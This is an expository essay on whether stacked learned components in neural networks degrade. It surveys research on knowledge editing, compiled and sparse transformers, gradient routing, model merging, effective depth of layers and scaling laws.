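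Even a perfectly contained edit can leave related facts out of date. If Messi moves to a club in Miami, his league and country of residence may change too, and the network may draw those facts from other weights. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They tested three editing methods on models of the time, counting only edits that had worked and related facts that the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy on the related questions was only 38% to 66%. Beginning the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact did better, beating ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model.

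Newer models and methods have not closed this gap. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect unrelated knowledge. The model gave the new answer about 69% of the time when asked directly, but correctly answered fewer than 9% of questions that required reasoning from it. In reasoning models, an edit could change the next word correctly, but the chain of thought could then lead back to the old fact. A simple system that looked up the new fact and put it in the prompt beat every method that altered weights, although it was slower to answer. Ren and colleagues think weight editing may still work under careful constraints.

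Older success rates also need discounting. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual tests with more realistic ones, in which a model has to produce the whole answer by itself. On one common set of questions, the success rate of the editing method MEND fell from 97% to 29% under the realistic tests, and that of another method, ROME, fell from 96% to 74%.

Side effects can be just as hard to see. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a cautious form of fine-tuning. The model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam did not change, but its accuracy at answering questions from contradictory retrieved documents fell from 59% to 47%, on facts that no edit had touched. The document test was deliberately harsh, but the model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which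 the exam score did not reflect either. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, the exam score did drop, to the level of guessing, while the measured success rate of the edits stayed at 100%.

Repeated editing doesn't always wreck a model, though. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied editors that rescale each new edit's training signal using the running average and spread of the signals from earlier edits. This keeps every change small and nearly perpendicular to the others, which the formula above suggests is desirable. After one such editor made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model scored 91% on recall of the new facts. In a separate test, the model's general language skills held up through 30,000 edits. Early edits also made later ones more successful.

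But the ripple problem remained. After the same editor made 20,000 edits to another model, Mistral-7B, the model scored 79% on recall and 37% on questions that required combining several facts. Without the rescaling, the edits left the model almost unchanged, and it still scored 30% on the combined questions. Builders can now insert a great many facts without breaking a network, but it will seldom answer correctly when a question depends on what follows from them, because a fact inside a network is not a self-contained part that can be replaced.

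### Writing the weights by hand

At the other extreme, people can choose every weight themselves instead of training. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention and feed-forward parts can do. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of the other variables, so the variables cannot interfere with each other.

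For example, a program might report at each position what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", a feed-forward part first marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention part then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and anyone can trace why this answer is right.

Compiled parts show that the transformer architecture does not force components to be irregular. ALTA, a 2024 successor from Google DeepMind, added loops and could express general methods for addition and for deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Ordinary training on examples often failed to find these methods, even though the network could represent them.

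This exactness requires somebody to know the program. Nobody can write a program for continuing an arbitrary English text, which is why people train language models. Compiled transformers also use space inefficiently, because they avoid the superposition that lets trained networks hold so much. For most tasks that people can specify this well, an ordinary program uses less compute and runs faster, and language models can now write many such programs.

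### Choosing where abilities go

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the content of a component to training but lets the builder choose its location. Normally every training example can adjust every weight. Here the builder multiplies each adjustment by a mask that depends on the example:

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

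Developers can control which weights a training example changes by multiplying each weight's update by a number, usually 1 to allow the change or 0 to block it. In one demonstration, a network learned to compress pictures of handwritten digits and reconstruct them. Training routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 to the other, and each half ended up holding the information about its own digits.

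They also used the method to confine a topic to a few neurons in a language model, then deleted those neurons. The model's loss on that topic rose sharply, including on related text they had not labelled. It seems that once some neurons specialise in a topic, much of the related learning happens in them too, so the labels do not have to be complete.

In 2025, Igor Shilov, Cloud and others tested a refined version of the method on a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they removed the model's knowledge of biology, restoring it took seven times as much retraining as it did when a leading method suppressed the knowledge after training. The refined method requires labelling data and deciding before training which abilities will matter, and it reduces general performance somewhat. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is uncertain how cleanly abilities would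 separate at full scale.

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead simplified the connections within a transformer. They forced nearly all of its weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers then removed everything the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss.

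One circuit closes quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons in the first layer detect whether a quotation mark is present and whether it is single or double. In a much later layer, an attention component finds the opening mark and copies its type forward so that the model outputs a matching one. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the brackets so far. The researchers correctly predicted from this that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A builder can therefore learn the limits within which a circuit works by reading it, but not from a test score.

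But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Drawing the boundaries between parts by hand can also reduce accuracy. In one informal experiment, people trained separate small networks to recognise petals and flower discs, then combined them to identify one kind of flower. The combined system was less than 80% accurate on a test where guessing would give 50%, while a small network trained on the whole task reached 92%.

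### Adding and averaging trained models

Model merging combines trained networks by doing arithmetic on their weights. It can fail badly when the networks order their neurons differently, even if they compute the same function. Suppose two tiny networks both compute max(0, x) − max(0, y). In the first, neuron 1 handles x, neuron 2 handles y, and the output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. The second has the same neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the weights gives both neurons an input of half of x plus half of y and sets both output weights to zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

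Merging works much better when the networks are fine-tuned copies of the same starting model, because their neurons still largely correspond. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a model's starting weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a task, and called the difference a task vector. Writing θ₀ for the starting weights and τᵢ for the vector of task i, the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

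where the builder chooses λ by testing. With pairs of image-recognition tasks, merged models kept about 99% of the accuracy of separate specialists on average. With eight tasks, the best merged model kept about 91%. Subtracting a vector can also remove a behaviour. Ilharco's group fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little effect on fluency.

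So far this looks like a small-scale version of the fourth premise, with each addition interfering a little more with the others. But some of the interference can be avoided. A 2023 method called TIES discards the smallest changes and picks one direction for each weight that some changes would raise and others would lower, which usually improves the result. Prateek Yadav and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models merge more successfully than small ones. Merging takes little compute and no further training, but the builder has little control over how two skills will interact and has to find out by testing.

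### The standard that stacking requires

If "specification" means exact specification, the third premise is largely true. People can compile small programs into weights, and they can test a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 on all 12,769 pairs of inputs. Nobody can compile a large language model this way or test it on every possible input.

Few stacks need components made to an exact specification. The layers of a single network do not have to meet individual standards, because training optimizes their joint output. Reinforcement learning extends this to longer tasks and can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Models that different teams build separately do need to meet individual standards, but a statistical tolerance is usually enough. How small ε must be depends on the height of the stack and on whether anything catches errors between the parts. Exact specification becomes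 necessary when a single failure would be unacceptable and nothing downstream could catch it, or when someone has to guarantee a system without testing it as a whole.

The weakness of statistical tolerance is that it depends on P, the source of the inputs, which stacking changes. A translation model that makes few mistakes on newspaper articles may make more on another model's summaries of those articles, and its original test results do not measure how many. Builders therefore have to measure each component on the inputs it will actually receive, and measure again whenever something upstream changes. This is laborious but requires no knowledge of how the component works inside.

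Training the parts together avoids much of this work but makes them harder to replace, because a part that is better on its own may not work with the others.

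## Stacking layers: what extra depth adds

Adding layers to a network is the most literal way to stack learned components. Deeper language models tend to perform better. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, the number of layers predicted the score even after controlling for other aspects of scale. But each added layer helps less than the one before. This could be because the layers fit together poorly, as a critic of irregular parts would argue, or because of how they are connected or trained.

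### What depth makes possible

Some problems require many operations in order. Suppose a text describes 1,024 successive shuffles of five cups, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. You could follow the shuffles one at a time, but it is faster to merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which leaves 512 shuffles, then 256, and after ten rounds a single combined shuffle. The merges within a round can happen at the same time, but each round depends on the results of the round before.

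A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many rounds it can run before it produces a token. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers of fixed depth, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe this class excludes the cup problem for series of unlimited length, although nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can solve the problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the series' length, so doubling the length requires only a constant number of extra layers.

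These results hold for every setting of the weights, including weights written by hand, so they are limits on the architecture. A transformer made of exact parts would have the same limits. The results don't show that trained models use their layers for this kind of work.

### What the later layers do

Effective depth is the number of layers that contribute new computation rather than small refinements. Csordás and his co-authors studied it mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. Most of their measurements used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and they repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

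They first divided the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream by the length of the stream itself. This ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. For much of the first half, layers tended to add vectors that pointed against the existing stream, which erases information. From around the middle, where the ratio dropped, layers mostly strengthened what was already there.

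A layer could add little but still matter a lot to the layers above it, so the group also skipped layers one at a time and recorded how the later ones changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it still affected the model's next token. The group then skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half made almost no difference there, except for a few layers at the very top. The later layers help determine the next token, but they seem to produce few results that other layers or positions reuse.

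That work appears to be refining the current prediction. A method called the logit lens applies the model's last step to the vector at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show the model's best guess so far. In Llama, these guesses began to converge on the final answer at roughly the layer where the other measurements changed. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top guesses in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that suit the context.

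Questions with several hops give a more direct test of whether layers build on one another. To name the birthplace of the author of a certain book, a model has to find the author first, and if it does both steps in one pass, the second must happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised how late the important layers come with a depth score,

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

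where e_l measures how strongly layer l affects later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. They used 20 questions for each number of hops and 20 maths problems for each level of difficulty. The score did not rise with either. In a smaller Llama model, they also replaced the vector for one number in a sum with an uninformative average, at one layer after another. Every number mattered until about the middle of the network. A model that worked through the sum in stages would have needed the later numbers for longer.

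Their last experiment compared two separately trained Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For each pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's stream from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative height, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. The larger model looked more like a stretched copy of the smaller one, doing similar work in smaller steps. If it had used its extra layers for something new, its top layers should have been hard to predict from the smaller model.

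This is good evidence of a broad pattern, but a linear map that captures most of the stream could miss a small piece of new computation. The samples were also small.

### Model size, training and harder problems

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to more of the Qwen 2.5 family. One of their measures of effective depth is the layer at which additions to the stream stop erasing and start strengthening. It gave these results for the base models, on a test of everyday language (HellaSwag), grade-school maths and contest maths (AIME24):

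| Model size | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |

Harder problems did not consistently use more layers. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the proportion of effective layers stays roughly constant, so larger models contain more layers that only refine. But the number of effective layers nearly tripled between the smallest model and the largest, which does not suggest that extra depth has stopped helping. The exact figures deserve little weight, because two measures based on the logit lens put the change to refinement much later, usually 75% to 97% of the way through the layers. For one model, one of these measures put the change at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other tests. The researchers acknowledge this instability.

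The proportion may also fall when builders add only depth. In controlled experiments, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that deeper models used their layers less effectively.

A more tightly controlled test partly contradicts the finding that difficulty makes no difference. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. For example, if Michael has a son John, and John has a sister Elizabeth, the model must say what Elizabeth is to Michael. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to do all its reasoning in one pass. The researchers controlled difficulty by setting the number of relationships in the chain. In several of the larger models, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller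 models showed little difference.

The researchers also changed one relationship in a story, then put back a vector from the original story at a single word and layer to see whether the original answer returned. This let them follow information as it moved between words. Models generally used more layers to combine that information when the chain of relationships was longer. The researchers call the evidence for this limited in ordinary pretrained models. It was clearer in models fine-tuned on the task, and strongest when the fine-tuning did not try to preserve general language ability. At least some of the failure to use depth flexibly therefore comes from what people train models to do.

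### Depth at a fixed size

Deeper models usually have more parameters, so it is hard to tell what depth itself contributes. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) built families of models with 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they kept the parameter count constant by narrowing the feed-forward parts whenever they added layers. They compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and then fine-tuned the models on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts. In one task, a model might see "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences during training and then have to interpret it as an object.

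Depth helped, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. In the largest family, a one-layer model had almost twice the perplexity of the best model, a gap of about 0.69 in loss. The best depth was 5 layers in the smallest family, 12 in the middle one and 24 in the largest, so bigger models benefited from more layers. Because the budget was fixed, adding layers meant making them narrower, and performance got worse once the feed-forward parts became narrower than the residual stream.

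On new combinations, accuracy levelled off after four to six layers on one task and after two to four on two others. The improvement was mostly in handling familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest models failed systematically on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. When Petty and colleagues compared models with equal perplexity, the deeper ones still did better, so depth was not helping only by improving general language ability. The work therefore found that depth helps such generalization up to a few layers, although Csordás and his co-authors cite it as finding that depth does not help. These models were tiny by current standards, so the layer counts may not apply to larger models.

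### Fitting loss against depth

Researchers have since tried to put a formula to these shrinking gains. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split the effect of model size on loss into a part for width m and a part for the number of layers ℓ:

$$L = L_0 + a\,m^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here D is the amount of training data, L₀ is the loss that no model could remove, and the remaining letters are constants. The paper fits the formula to about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a set of training runs that DeepMind published in 2022. The depth exponent β was 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3, so the depth part of the loss is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ. If that part were 0.2 at 20 layers, it would be about 0.1 at 40 and 0.05 at 80, so the second doubling would add twice as many layers as the first but reduce the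 loss by half as much.

Layers could produce such a curve in more than one way. They might take small steps along a smooth path, with more layers allowing finer steps. Or many layers might do roughly the same job, so that their errors partly cancel, as when averaging the readings of many thermometers. If each of ℓ layers contributes an equal share of the answer and their errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average is proportional to 1/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly proportional to that squared error.

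Liu and his co-authors think averaging is the main explanation. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, 99.6% of tokens received small, fairly even updates throughout the middle layers. Updates were smaller in deeper models, and those of neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which does not fit a smooth path. They also trained small networks to imitate much deeper ones. The exponent approached 3 with enough training when the deep network followed a smooth path, but stayed near 1, as in the Chinchilla data, when its layers were independent.

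Layers can still do different things. Given a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, one group of layers in a larger Pythia model seems to retrieve stored information about the tower, and a later group extracts "Seattle". Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may average within such groups while the groups build on one another. Extra layers would then mostly enlarge existing groups. They did not derive the formula or this account from first principles, and they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same curve.

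Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, worked out the averaging exactly for a simplified transformer. Its task was to find the two earlier examples most similar to a new one and average their labels. With L layers, the error is

$$R_L = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

where A is the average squared error of a single layer and C is the average product of the errors of two different layers. C measures the error that layers share. If A is 1 and C is 0.2, the error is 1 with one layer, 0.4 with four and 0.25 with sixteen, and it never falls below 0.2.

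Errors that differ between layers shrink as the stack grows, which contradicts the fourth premise of the stacking argument, but shared errors set a floor that extra layers cannot lower. In this task the floor came from the attention formula, which cannot easily give exactly half its weight to each of two examples and none to the rest. When Peng and colleagues replaced it with a simpler linear formula, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers, so the choice of formula largely determined how much depth could help.

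### The curse of depth

Later layers may also be weak because the residual stream grows with depth. Most current language models use pre-norm layers, which first rescale their input to a standard size but add their output to the unscaled stream. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that the squared lengths add up, so after L layers the stream has a typical length of √L. After 4 layers its length is 2, and adding another vector of length 1 at right angles turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers its length is 8, and a vector of the same length turns it by only about 7 degrees. Later layers can compensate by writing longer vectors, but a common training technique called weight decay discourages the large weights they would need.

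Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, worked out how this growth affects a layer. Because the layer divides its input by the stream's spread σ, a small change in the stream comes out as roughly the original change plus a term proportional to 1/σ. As σ grows, that extra term shrinks and the layer comes close to passing its input through unchanged. To bound how strongly the whole network can respond to a change at the bottom, they multiply one factor per layer, each roughly 1 + A/σ for some constant A. If A is 1 and σ starts at 2 and doubles at every layer, the factors are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, and their product stays below 2.4 however many layers there are.

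The theory assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, and it shows only that the variance, σ², grows at a rate between linear and exponential. The experiments are more convincing. Sun and his co-authors removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that many of the deeper ones made little difference. In BERT-Large, an older model that rescales the stream after each addition, removing deep layers did the most damage. They then trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the rescaling happened, and found the same contrast.

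Their fix, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the rescaled input to layer l by √l. In a small model, this kept the variance in the deepest layers to about 25, instead of 175. It lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.7 in a model with one billion parameters, and lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a model with seven billion, trained on 20 billion tokens. Sun and colleagues also found that removing deep layers did more harm with LayerNorm Scaling, which is consistent with those layers contributing more.

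Others have questioned this account. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers and did not improve the use of later ones. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training generally made more use of their depth.

Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, reject this diagnosis. They think the growing stream helps a network keep track of which layer it is in. Their method gives all layers a shared set of scaling factors and adjusts them with a simple formula based on depth. In the trained models, this reduced what later layers read from the stream and amplified what they wrote to it, so the stream grew even larger than usual.

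In tests on narrow models with 48 to 512 layers, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and the ordinary pre-norm design stopped improving after 256. With the new method, a small change in how layers read and write, the loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers, for less than 0.02% more computation. The 512-layer model had only 111 million parameters, so this is not yet evidence about leading models.

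### Swapping, repeating and looping layers

Several groups have found that language models tolerate changes to their middle layers surprisingly well, which suggests that these layers don't have to fit together precisely. Vedang Lad and colleagues found in 2024 that models still worked after losing a layer or having two neighbouring layers swapped, as long as the change didn't involve the first or last layers. In the same year, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half of a model's layers with little effect on its score in a broad multiple-choice exam. Its performance on maths fell much more, so the removed layers do matter for some tasks.

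When Qi Sun and colleagues replaced several middle layers with copies of a single one, performance fell faster than when they skipped those layers. Similar layers are evidently not interchangeable, which fits the idea that they make different errors. Whole blocks of layers are easier to repeat. In 2023, the Korean company Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them into a 48-layer model called SOLAR. The join hurt performance at first, but after further training SOLAR outperformed the original model.

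Looped transformers are designed to run the same layers several times, feeding each round's output into the next, so depth can grow without new parameters. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small block run repeatedly could nearly match a much deeper ordinary transformer on several synthetic reasoning tasks. That same year, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, and it improved on reasoning tests when it ran more rounds.

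Looping may also encourage a network to build on its own results. Csordás and colleagues trained MoEUT, a design with shared layers, on maths problems and found that it used more of its depth than a standard transformer. When trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT reached 63% accuracy on problems longer than any in training, compared with 48% for the standard transformer. When the models also had to predict the questions, MoEUT fell to 36% and the standard transformer to 41%, so what the network had to predict mattered as much as the architecture.

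The most striking gains from depth come from outside language. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, most researchers had used networks of two to five layers. Kevin Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks with up to 1,024 layers could learn to control simulated bodies far better. A humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards its goal. With 16 layers it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over the wall of a maze. These networks learned by predicting which future states follow from an action, but several more traditional training methods gained little from the same depth. Controlling a simulated body is very different from writing text, but the result is evidence against any general claim that adding learned layers soon stops producing new abilities.

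### Architecture, training or irregular parts

Most of this evidence points to architecture and training as the causes of diminishing returns from added layers. The clearest evidence comes from the two 130-million-parameter models. Gradient descent produced the layers in both, but moving the rescaling step changed which layers contributed most. If irregularity alone made layers high in the stack useless, that change should not have mattered. The models that gained layers gradually and the reinforcement-learning results suggest that training matters too.

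Irregularity may still have a smaller role. Some of the gain from extra layers does seem to come from averaging away their separate errors, which wouldn't exist if every layer did its job exactly. But averaging requires errors that differ, not parts that fit badly, and it gives diminishing returns with mass-produced thermometers too.

It is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the task of predicting text. Liu and his co-authors suggest that next-token prediction may not break down into a smooth series of small steps, which would push any residual network towards averaging. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a related pattern in protein models, where skipping later layers had little effect on the remaining computation, and this became more pronounced with scale. Models that did not generate proteins one unit at a time also had a weak region among their early layers, so the training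 objective may partly determine which layers are underused.

### Writing as extra depth

In the cup problem, a language model can get around its fixed number of layers by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle, so it has to work out only one shuffle at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve such problems at any length if the number of tokens it may write grows in proportion to the input.

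Reasoning models probably get better results by running the same layers more times. When Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions trained to write long chains of thought, the reasoning versions did better but used no more of their layers per token.

Writing each token also discards small disturbances in the vector that produced it, much as a logic gate restores a voltage. But later steps then depend on what the model put into words, and the text it learned from often omits intermediate reasoning. For example, Csordás and his co-authors point out that published papers rarely spell out their arithmetic.

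## What scaling curves show about diminishing returns

When builders add layers to a language model, they usually also widen the layers and train on more text. Scaling laws describe how much these changes together lower the loss. The curves flatten, but they could do so for several reasons. If the parts fit together worse and worse, that would affect the shape of the curves in a particular way.

### The Chinchilla formula

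The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It has the form

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/Nᵃ is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and B/Dᵇ is the loss that comes from training on too little text. E is what would remain if both were infinite. Some of E is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. If a story reports the toss of a fair coin, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.69 on the word "heads".

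Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from their positions and colours on a published chart, and found that DeepMind's constants did not fit them. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its paper had rounded the results. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and B = 2085.43, with exponents a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

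With these constants, a given amount of computation goes furthest with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind actually used for its Chinchilla model. At that ratio the formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |
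| 1,000 billion | 20 trillion | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so each row uses about 100 times as much compute as the one above. The first step lowers the loss by 0.176 and the second by 0.077. A third step, to 10 trillion parameters, would lower it by 0.034. Over the first two steps, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 11.9% to 14.2% and then to 15.3%. It could never pass 16.2%.

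Returns diminish, but very regularly. The loss above E falls from 0.314 to 0.138 to 0.061, so each step removes about 56% of what remained. This makes a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. If parts fitted together worse as models grew, each step should remove a smaller share than the last, and the line would bend. On linear axes, an ordinary power law looks flat at the far end, so flattening there doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

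The scaling trend has held across large increases in training compute. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its training compute. Liu cites this result in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, an overview of his group's work on scaling, including the study of depth described earlier.

### How much the fitted curve can settle

The largest Chinchilla models in the data had about 16 billion parameters, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. The value of E is especially uncertain. DeepMind put it at 1.69 and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82. That difference is larger than the whole gain from 100 billion to 1,000 billion parameters.

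A loss curve with a low floor and a slow decline and one with a high floor and a fast decline can look almost the same over the range anyone has tested. To measure how much this matters, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for formulas that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. They then extended the formulas to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 among equally good formulas.

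Some of this disagreement comes from poor fitting, because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting doesn't remove all of it. On artificial data, two formulas within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

This uncertainty leaves some room for scepticism. In the simplified transformer that Peng and colleagues analysed, errors common to all the layers set a floor that extra depth could not lower. In a real model, such a floor would be part of E, and fitting this formula could not separate it from the unpredictability of the text. A straight line rules out parts that fit together noticeably worse as models grow within the tested range, but it does not rule out a constant extra error in every model of this design.

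### Learning common skills first

A good explanation of the power law would help, because it would say what is running short. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge consists of discrete chunks, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the n most common skills then still lacks skills for a share proportional to

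$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+\alpha}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}$$

which is a power law in n. If α is 0.35, close to the exponents in the corrected Chinchilla formula, learning ten times as many skills removes about 55% of the remaining loss. Each skill can arrive suddenly, but the average over thousands of them falls smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into groups that seemed to need the same skill, and tentatively found that the sizes of these groups roughly followed the expected power law. Later researchers proved versions of the idea for several simple kinds of network. The idea is harder to test on real text because the boundaries between skills are unclear.

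On this account, the thousandth skill may work as well as the first and fit in just as easily, but it lowers the loss less because fewer sentences need it. The model only adds up what each skill contributes, so it doesn't show whether skills still work when a task needs several at once.

Making a skill more common in the training data may lead a model to learn it sooner. Developers do this by choosing text with a lot of mathematics and code. Models would otherwise learn those skills much later, after more common material such as forum posts and celebrity news.

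### Crowded features and fainter patterns

Superposition leads to a power law in a different way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied a small model that had to store more features than its vectors had dimensions. With only weak superposition, the model kept the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred, much as in the account based on skills. With strong superposition, the model stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them.

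Interference is weaker in wider networks, so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the width. Doubling the width halves it. Liu compares a simple linear model to a basket that holds a limited number of solid bricks, and a language model to a bottle of compressible gases, where more features always fit but at higher pressure.

This explanation comes closest to the argument about irregular parts, since the components do interfere with each other. But the interference affects larger models less than smaller ones.

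Liu combines this with his group's finding that the depth part of the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. A transformer has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters, so if builders increase width and depth in proportion, the parameter count N grows as m³, and a loss proportional to 1/m is proportional to 1/N^(1/3). The fitted Chinchilla exponent is 0.35. For training time, Liu's group derives another exponent of 1/3 from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. As the probability a model gives the right token approaches 1, the training signal that raises it weakens, so each further gain takes longer.

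When N and D grow together, the loss above E is then proportional to compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives about 49 times. Liu argues that none of these terms will level off at any finite scale, but he thinks better designs could improve the exponents. He estimates that four times the compute might halve the loss above E if layers built on one another instead of averaging and if training avoided the fading signal. He presents this as the most optimistic case, and nobody has built such a system.

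A third group of researchers looks for the cause in the structure of language. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained networks on artificial sentences generated by nested rules. With more data, the networks learned correlations over longer distances and used them to build deeper representations of the rules. Each new level of representation produced a step in performance, and together these steps made up the scaling curve.

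Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this idea into a prediction for real text. Their reasoning starts with two measurements of a body of text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its final value as n^−γ. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P, and a model can use a correlation only if it stands out from that noise. The longest usable distance is therefore about

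$$n^*(P) \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

and the loss above its floor falls as

$$L(P) - H_\infty \sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

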